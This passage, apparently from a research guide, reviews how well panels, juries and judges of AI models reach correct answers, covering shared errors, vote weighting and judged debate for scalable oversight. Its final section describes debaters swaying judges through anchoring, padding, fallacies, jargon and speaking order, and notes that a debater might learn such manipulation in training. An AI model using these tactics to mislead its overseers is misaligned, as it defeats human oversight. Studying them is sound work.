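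If panel members vote together more often than independent voters would, they may share errors. Easy questions also produce agreement, so Sasahara and colleagues treat a shortage of split votes as a warning sign only if it remains after allowing for question difficulty and differences between the members. The comparison works only for votes cast before any discussion.

### How far real models share errors

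The largest recent test of a mixed panel, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), had up to eight models from different families assess 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with the conferences' own reviews. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

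The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 is measured against human reviewers, who also share some errors, so it is not the effective number from the formula. Eight equally accurate voters would have an effective number in that range if r were between 0.24 and 0.33.

When the researchers pooled everything the eight models had written, 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised were still missing. Pooling is a more forgiving test than a vote, since a weakness counts as found if a single model mentions it.

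Wei and colleagues also simulated the later stages of review, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss and an area chair decides. The models' scores moved together and the shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when nine AI decision-makers played the chair in the study, all nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones. A jury can therefore be unanimously wrong because of what it has read, and adding jurors would not help.

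The researchers tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. However, they judged the panel against human opinion rather than the papers' true quality. The main count of omissions gave no credit for problems that only the models had noticed, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models agreed for good reasons.

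Models can disagree a great deal and still share blind spots. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers, and the correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four of the models rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the other two did so for 7–17%. Such differences in strictness can make a panel look diverse without showing that one model will catch what another misses.

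Medical questions give a more direct measure of how often models are wrong when they agree. According to a Russian news report, Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg had ten models classify 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. The three strongest models agreed on 90 claims, and 31% of those verdicts contradicted the medical experts. If three independent models were each right 70% of the time, only about 7% of their unanimous verdicts on yes-or-no questions would be wrong.

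In 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts, the models labelled a claim disputed when the experts considered it plainly true or false. One example was the false claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar, which the models treated as possibly true if someone added sugar or honey. These errors apparently came more from a shared tendency to hedge than from shared false beliefs. A panel limited to yes or no answers could not hedge in this way, so its rate of shared error might differ.

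Shared errors also limit how much a jury can improve on a single judge. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether an answer to a question was correct. They formed every possible three-member jury from the five best. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, 89.55%, a difference well within the margin of error. If the three jurors had erred independently, a jury with their individual accuracies would have been right about 97% of the time.

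The judges could see the reference answer, so their task was easier than the hospital manager's. Some of the shared errors may have come from answers that were hard to match against the reference, or from mistakes in the automatic marking.

Laddha and colleagues also let three judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. None of these discussions scored higher than its strongest judge did alone. The best discussion, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, while one copy alone scored 87.81%. A discussion among different models scored 3.29 points lower than the best of those models alone. The researchers suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can spread.

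Nobody has established why models from different companies make similar mistakes. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes an experiment in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The researchers speculate that the similarity comes from shared data, training on other models' output and similar alignment methods. They measured how alike the responses were, not whether they were wrong, but the same causes could also lead models to make the same mistakes.

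### Choosing the members

Models from different companies can still make the same errors, so the organiser has to measure how much their errors overlap. The most direct way is to give the candidate models questions with known answers, then count how often two of them are wrong on the same question and how often they give the same wrong answer. The test questions should resemble the ones the panel will face, including the misleading ones, because a test of easy questions would miss the errors that matter.

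Comparing the models with one another cannot replace checking them against known answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that, unless three reviewers err independently, their pattern of agreement may be equally consistent with all of their selections being right and with all being wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used judges from three model families, points out that comparing the families cannot reveal a bias towards a style of writing if all three have it.

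Overlap can, however, help to estimate how much everybody missed. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening*, three reviewers look for acceptable papers in a large pile. Among the good papers that the third reviewer missed, the first alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the first two work independently, all three missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 good papers. If they tend to notice the same papers, as models do, the true number is higher. An organiser could apply the same method to confirmed faults in a program. A high estimate would show that the panel is missing a lot, though a low one would not rule that out.

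Accuracy matters as well as variety. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and all three are independent, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the best model would do better alone. Differences between real models can be at least this large. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one serious flaw in each of 200 published articles and asked four current models to review them. Their detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

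Variety is most useful when the panel pools its findings instead of voting. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports a test on 219 proposed changes to open-source programs. At the same cost of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, a modest gain over the 61.3% caught by the best arrangement using one model.

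### Ways of counting

#### Majority

A majority vote needs no information about the members and is hard to manipulate through eloquence or claimed certainty. In the dose program it returns "safe".

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so a program needs a rule for which ones count as the same. Some methods choose the answer that most resembles the others, which favours whatever most members said. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Agent-Forest, with four small models. Agent-Forest averaged 60.1% across four sets of questions, while the best model alone averaged 62.7%.

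#### Confidence-weighted votes

In confidence-weighted voting, each model states how sure it is of its answer, and a program adds up the percentages for each answer. Suppose A, B and C are each 60% confident that the dose program is safe, and D and E are each 95% confident that it is not. "Safe" gets 180 points and "unsafe" gets 190, so the minority wins. If A, B and C raise their confidence to 70%, "safe" gets 210 points and wins.

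Adding percentages undervalues high confidence. If the models are independent and their confidence is accurate, the correct method is to multiply their odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so D and E together give odds of 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, for "unsafe". A, B and C, at 70% each, give only about 12.7 to 1 for "safe". "Unsafe" is then about 28 times as likely as "safe", and "safe" would win only if A, B and C were each at least 88% confident.

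Either way, the result depends on the models' own confidence figures. If A, B and C are also 95% confident, "safe" wins under both methods. Multiplying odds also makes shared errors more dangerous, because it treats three versions of one mistake as three separate pieces of evidence. An organiser who wants to use confidence should first test each model on questions with known answers, to check that answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. They should also record the figures before the discussion, since Kumaran and colleagues found that contradiction can lower a model's confidence far more than it should.

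#### Rankings

Members can rank all the answers instead of choosing one. Under the Borda count, each voter gives 4 points to the best of five texts, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0. Suppose A, B and C rank A's text first and D's second, because D's point about age zero impressed them. D and E rank D's text first, E's second and A's third. A's text gets 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16 points, and D's gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17. D's text wins, although three of the five voters preferred A's.

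A ranking can therefore show that the majority found an objection serious, which a single vote would not show. The outcome depends on how the organiser combines the rankings. Gao and colleagues used a method that searches for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. It would put A's text above D's, because the voters prefer A's by three to two. Rankings also reward good writing. If the members rank only the bare answers "safe" and "unsafe", the result is the same as a majority vote.

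#### Reliability-weighted votes

Reliability weighting gives more influence to members with better records. If D and E vote "unsafe" and are each right 90% of the time on questions like this one, multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1 for "unsafe". If A, B and C vote "safe" and are each right 60% of the time, theirs give about 3.4 to 1 for "safe". The weights come from past performance, so a model cannot gain influence just by sounding certain.

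Chen and colleagues try to estimate reliability without any known answers. In their method, LLM-PeerReview, four models answer a question and then score all four answers from 1 to 5. To reduce the effect of position, each judge sees the answers in overlapping groups of three, both forwards and backwards, so it scores every answer six times. The simple version averages the scores and picks the highest. The weighted version alternates between two steps until the results settle:

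1. Estimate each answer's true score from the judges' scores, relying more on judges that seem accurate.
2. Estimate how each judge tends to misjudge, for example by giving a 5 to answers that deserve a 3, by comparing its scores with the estimates from step 1.

| | Facts | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each set | 75.3 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 65.9 |
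| Simple average of scores | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| Reliability-weighted | 77.0 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |

Weighting scored only 0.4 points higher than a simple average, with nearly all of the gain on the harder mathematics. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 62.7, so the weighted panel beat it by about five points. But an organiser who knew which model was best at each kind of question could score 65.9 by using that model alone.

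Much of the gain did not require several judges either. When Llama-3.1-8B alone scored the four answers, the ones it chose averaged 66.4, far above the 53.5 for Llama's own answers. This is encouraging for oversight because it shows that a model can pick out answers better than those it can write.

The weighted version assumes that the judges err independently once the true score is fixed, so it gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest. In the dose program, if A, B and C share a blind spot, this method would count their agreement as evidence of reliability and give D and E less weight. Weights based on known answers avoid this problem as long as the test questions expose the blind spot.

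#### Required consensus

An organiser can also set a minimum number of votes for accepting an answer, and send every question that falls short to a person. In the earlier panel of five independent models, requiring at least four votes would settle 56% of questions, and 94.5% of those answers would be right. Requiring all five would settle 17%, with 98.6% right. For the dose program, either rule would send the question back to the manager without an answer, which is the best result any of these rules can guarantee here.

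This approach has limits, since almost a third of the three models' unanimous verdicts on the health claims were wrong. The consensus must also exist before the models talk, because requiring them to discuss until they agree encourages a minority to give in. Laddha and colleagues tested discussions that aimed for unanimity, with a majority vote as the fallback, and accuracy fell.

### What the clinical councils add

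Misaghi and colleagues tested ophthalmology councils in which a chair settled the answer instead of a vote. The councils did better than the average of their members but did not always beat their best member. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in about 9% of cases, while its council did so in 16%. Both GPT-5.2 and the larger GPT-5.2 Pro were also more likely than their councils to give a complete list of possible diagnoses and a complete treatment plan. The researchers suggest that weaker members may have diluted strong answers.

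The members mostly succeeded on the same cases as their councils. Of the cases that either a council or one of its members diagnosed correctly, both were right in about 88–92%. This fits the small gain in accuracy for the leading models. The members differed more on safety, so the council had more to correct there.

Omitting something important accounted for a larger share of the councils' harmful answers (60.4%) than of the individual models' (44.5%). Misaghi and colleagues suggest that councils may drop findings that lack agreement, even clinically relevant ones. But the councils gave fewer harmful answers of both kinds. Harm by omission alone fell from about 14% of the individual models' answers to 10% of the councils', and harm that involved a wrong recommendation fell from about 17% to 6%. The councils therefore reduced bad advice much more than omissions, and a council could easily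 lose a lone warning about patients aged zero.

The amount of harm the study found depends on the grader. The leading models' harm rate was 22.5% with the first grader and 33.2% with a second AI grader, OpenAI's o4-mini. Every council did better than the average of its members with both graders, but the open-source council's reduction in harm was 9 points with o4-mini, down from 16.5 with the first grader.

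### When a vote should decide

A vote suits questions with a definite answer, where the organiser has tested the panel's members on similar questions and a mistake would be easy to undo. It is a poor way to look for rare faults. Suppose each of five independent models has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, such as a dose that doubles at age zero. At least one model notices it 92% of the time, but a majority does only 32% of the time, so a vote would miss the fault in most of the cases where some model had noticed it.

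Accepting every objection is impractical because models raise many that don't identify a real problem. The four models Hamroun tested recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of articles already published in leading journals. Somebody has to check the objections, and a judge is more useful for this than a vote count.

GitHub's code review service offers both voting and checking by another model. According to Help Net Security, its cheapest tier has four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them report the same problem, so a bug that only one reviewer spots can go unreported. The middle tier has three reviewers and another model that checks their findings, opening other files if necessary. In one case a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, and the checker dropped the warning after finding that another file already handled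 this. GitHub estimates that the middle tier catches 61% of issues at a median cost of $1.18 per review, and the cheapest catches 57% at $0.19. The tiers may differ in other ways too, so the checker may not account for the whole difference.

When a judge decides, the vote count can still serve as background, but the judge should see it after the arguments. A judge who first learns that three models voted "safe" may look less carefully at the arguments of the two that did not. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when the system presents a single agreed answer.

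Split votes also help a supervisor with limited time decide which answers to check. In the panel of five independent models at 70%, reviewing every three-to-two vote means checking 44% of the questions and finding 81% of the majority's mistakes. In the trick question panel, it means checking 29% of the questions and finding only 48% of the mistakes. That panel's unanimous answers are wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the independent panel, and a supervisor who reviews only split votes would miss these errors. The supervisor should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous answers.

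## How well judges decide after reading a debate

Handing the decision to a judge helps only if the judge decides better after reading the exchange than before. Researchers have mostly tested this with judged debate, comparing the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when deciding alone and after consultancy.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Debate first clearly helped judges when the debaters knew something the judges did not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read the story. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. They could ask the debaters questions and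 decided when to end the debate.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0) and showed the judge only about 3.5% of the story. The researchers scored judges on their confidence in the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Human debate was the only format in which the average judge scored higher than someone who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped immediately.

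When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. A second debater therefore seems to help more when the first is good at deceiving.

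In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the method to work with AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model chose the one it rated most persuasive.

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

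More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference. Human judges were right more often when they were more confident. Dropping verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

These gains depended on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence it lacked, rather than from helping it reason about evidence it already had.

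### Debates without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by testing nine sets of questions, only three of which came with a text that the judge could not see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but every judge did better when it could read the text. On written questions with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them.

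Debate still beat consultancy on every type of question. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a stronger baseline, and debate had at most a small advantage over it when there was no hidden text.

### How much depends on the consultant

A later experiment lets us estimate how low the bar is. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and cited scientific sources. The table shows how often people were right before and after a debate or consultation.

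| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views because consultancy misled them, moving them from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of cases, compared with 8.6% in debates. The experiment is a milder test of strong beliefs than it sounds, since sceptics were almost as accurate as the others at the start. Their general views evidently had little bearing on many of these particular claims.

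In the published figures, people reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it did not. If people responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Many current models are right more often than that on questions of this kind.

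Kenton and colleagues examined this more realistic case using sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the question type. Overall, judges were at least as accurate in these sessions as in the corresponding debates, and often more so. But they accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, where an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones.

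A supervisor who wants as many correct verdicts as possible may therefore do well to trust a good model without a debate. There is more reason to have another model argue the other side if the supervisor fears occasional confident errors, as the hospital manager should.

### Correcting false beliefs in people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether a debate can change the mind of a judge who starts out wrong. It covers 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts by AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The topics were ten technologies that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers.

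The researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They used the answers to form groups in which about half the people held a true general belief and half a false one. Each person then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the American government in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research and gave up because the idea was not viable. People stated their confidence, read three rounds of debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

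| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 35% changed their answer, compared with 11% of the 38 who were right. This difference suggests that the debate did not merely confuse everyone into guessing, which would also have raised the group's accuracy because it started below 50%. After consultancy the two rates were almost equal, at 41% and 44%, yet confidence rose more than it did after debate.

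The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. If 92 people guessed at random, they would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven, and the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% is within the margin of error. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which could also be chance.

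Khan and colleagues' human judges did far better, at 88%, but they had verified quotations. Here the researchers told people not to look anything up, so they had to choose between two accounts they could not check. The test statements are also a weakness, because the researchers wrote them and no specialist checked them. One of the general statements counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a careful reader might reject, depending on what counts as an organ.

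### Mixed results for model judges

In the same study, researchers gave the debates to eight AI models. The table shows the models' accuracy when they were not told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
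| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so reading a debate could do little to raise their accuracy but could still lower it. The small models lost accuracy mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

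To create judges that start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds for good reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model weighed these conflicting instructions rather than how it would treat a belief of its own.

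Rahman and colleagues got a better result from a similar technique, in which they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human participants. With these personas, it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debates in which the debaters knew the same details. Without a persona, it judged 69.8% correctly, about the same as the human participants. Nobody has explained why playing a person with biases would make a model a better judge, and the other study found no comparable benefit.

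### Juries of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports its highest human accuracy for juries of three. Their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

The researchers formed 72 hypothetical juries afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate in three of the experiments. The weighted vote was right for 47 juries and the simple vote for 45. The weighted vote also led by two juries before the debate, so the debate improved both by the same amount. Across the three experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is close to the simple vote's result.

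Juries whose members mostly started with the same false belief were right only 44.4% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes, compared with 86.1% for juries whose members mostly started with a true one. An organiser therefore needs to recruit jurors who don't share a misconception, just as a panel needs models that don't share one.

Real discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy in two experiments. In the first, small groups of people read a debate and then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after talking, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the second, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is within the margin of error. On this evidence, human jurors should give separate verdicts for the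 organiser to count, without meeting first.

### Juries of models

Juries of AI models did not benefit from voting in the same way. A simple vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold a true belief and some a false one, raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is not a significant gain. Seven copies did no better than three. Confidence is also a less reliable sign of a right answer with models, since those told to hold a false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

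Requiring the three copies to agree lowered accuracy. The majority was right in 49.0% of cases before they talked, and the jury was right in 44.0% afterwards. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a jury that failed to agree as wrong. Up to two-thirds of the juries that went from right to wrong may have failed to agree rather than reached a wrong verdict. For a supervisor, a failure to agree is less harmful than a wrong verdict, because it shows that a person should look at the question.

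Still, jury members faced pressure to conform. When juries had to agree, minority members changed their answers 54% of the time and majority members 5%. When juries did not have to agree, minority members changed their answers 25% of the time and majority members 8%.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these juries, members in the minority switched 27.8% of the time when they were wrong and 11.1% of the time when they were right. In juries of seven copies of Claude, they switched 8.6% of the time when wrong and 16.5% when right.

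The variety of models may not explain the mixed juries' results, because the researchers also gave the members of these juries random personas, combining attributes such as religion, gender and political affiliation. Members of mixed juries were also less likely to adopt the false beliefs they had been told to hold, which may have made them easier to correct. The study did not test mixed models without personas, or a mixed jury that voted without discussion.

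### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In most of these experiments, the organiser told each debater what to defend, but in the proposer-and-critic format of Elasky and colleagues, both models chose their own positions. The critic was a copy of the proposer. A weaker judge could see the whole problem and marked the proposer's answer right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

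The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
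| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, so it had little to add, and the judge also checked less after a critic had commented. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. The size of the gain is also uncertain. With a simpler instruction to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

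Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had been approving too few answers, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one case of each outcome. In the first, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic stated the correct limit, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

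The second case closely resembles the dose program. A program gave the wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the code treated zero as a special case. The code had no such line, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection. The same thing could happen if the manager asked a weak model to check D's warning.

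A single criticism was enough for judges in the successful pairs, who gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when the researchers removed all later speeches. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one turn and three. But in a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues recorded, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's errors. Their judges could not see the story, so only the opposing debater could show that a claim was misleading. A reply probably helps more when the judge cannot check a claim alone.

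The successful judges scored within three points of their critics, so a supervisor could have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdict directly. The judge is meant to protect against a mistaken or dishonest critic, but these critics could give their own verdicts and had no instruction to deceive. The experiment shows that a judge can make use of what a good critic knows, but it does not show whether the judge would reject misleading arguments.

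### From two assigned sides to several unnamed answers

Most of the judges described here decided debates with assigned sides, where one of the two answers is guaranteed to be right. In an anonymised panel discussion, all five members may be wrong, so the judge needs the option of rejecting every answer. Elasky and colleagues' judges had that option, which makes their results more relevant to a panel than those of the larger studies of assigned debate.

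When debaters are assigned sides, each answer has one advocate, however many models believe it. A panel's organiser can give the judge the same balance by grouping the anonymised texts by answer and putting the objections to each answer after it.

Panel members give the answers they actually reached, whereas debaters in an assigned debate may have to defend answers they didn't reach. Knowing the models' actual answers is useful when the models are usually right. The danger, which Kenton and colleagues measured, is that judges accept a sincere wrong answer as readily as a sincere correct one if nobody challenges it. Every answer that reaches the judge should therefore come with at least one criticism from another member, even when the whole panel agrees.

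Anonymous debaters can also differ in skill. In most of the experiments with AI debaters, both sides were copies of the same model, so neither was consistently more fluent. In a panel of different models, the best writer may win whether or not its answer is right, and removing its name doesn't remove that advantage. Jiang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, comes closest to this situation. Judges who read separate arguments by two different models did worse than if they had trusted the better model.

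The most useful document for the manager may be a short one that gives the answer "safe", the objection that the dose doubles at age zero, and a way to run the program. Before reading it, the manager should write down an answer and a confidence level, as the participants in the two largest human studies did. If the manager later changes sides, that record makes it possible to ask which claim caused the change and whether anyone checked it.

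## How judges can be misled, and what protects them

Irving, Christiano and Amodei based judged debate on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage. In the dose program example, D only has to point to patients aged zero, while A has to explain away a doubled dose.

The premise may not hold for every question or every judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for asking when debate favours the truth. D could lose its advantage if A's writing style sways the judge, if A's argument is too tangled for D to find the error, or if A has learned in training which mistakes the judge tends to make.

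### Style that sways the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the way a debater argues can change a verdict when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The judges were people who had not read the story.

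The researchers generated a plain debate for each story, then rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals with one of four techniques: relying on information the judge had seen early (anchoring), adding length, reasoning fallaciously, or using technical or legal jargon. The side given the technique was right in half of the rewritten debates. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates, of which 4 were plain and 64 rewritten.

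The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range: 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. If judges would otherwise split evenly, the debater with the right answer would win about 59% of the time when it used a technique and about 41% when its opponent used one.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way, and they sent the rest back for rewriting. The result therefore shows how people respond to manipulation that has already worked on a model, rather than to average attempts. A debater trained against an AI judge might learn the same kind of manipulation. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study cannot show which one a judge should watch for.

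Only 30% of participants could name the manipulated side, and 11% could name the technique. Those who named the side chose it 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who notice a manipulation may discount it. But they asked about manipulation after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

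The experiment is also a harsher test than a real debate in one respect, because the opponent's text stayed the same. The opponent could not respond to the manipulated version by pointing out a fallacy or putting the jargon into plain words. Whether a live opponent could undo the 8.6 points is an open question.

#### Who speaks first

Judges in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may be due to one pair of stories being harder than the other, rather than to an advantage in speaking first.

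Other evidence suggests that order does matter, although not always in the same direction. As described earlier, some small AI judges strongly favour the first argument. Previous work had found that judges can favour the second speaker when debaters take turns, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had its debaters write simultaneously. An organiser therefore cannot correct for order by giving one position a fixed handicap.

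Stronger AI judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers, but not immune. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reversed its verdict in 32% of cases when the answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. Meaningless padding also affected the small model more, with a bias of 55% compared with about 13% for MiniMax.

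Drawing the order at random spreads the advantage evenly between right and wrong answers, but it doesn't make judges more accurate. In the detective debates, accuracy was 63% with one order and 41% with the other, an average of 52%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. An AI judge is better protected by running it twice, once with each order, and accepting the verdict only if it stays the same. A person can't read the same debate afresh a second time, but an organiser with a jury can give each order to half of the jurors. If the jury splits according to which text its members read first, the verdict depends on the order and should not be accepted.

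#### How many claims a debater makes

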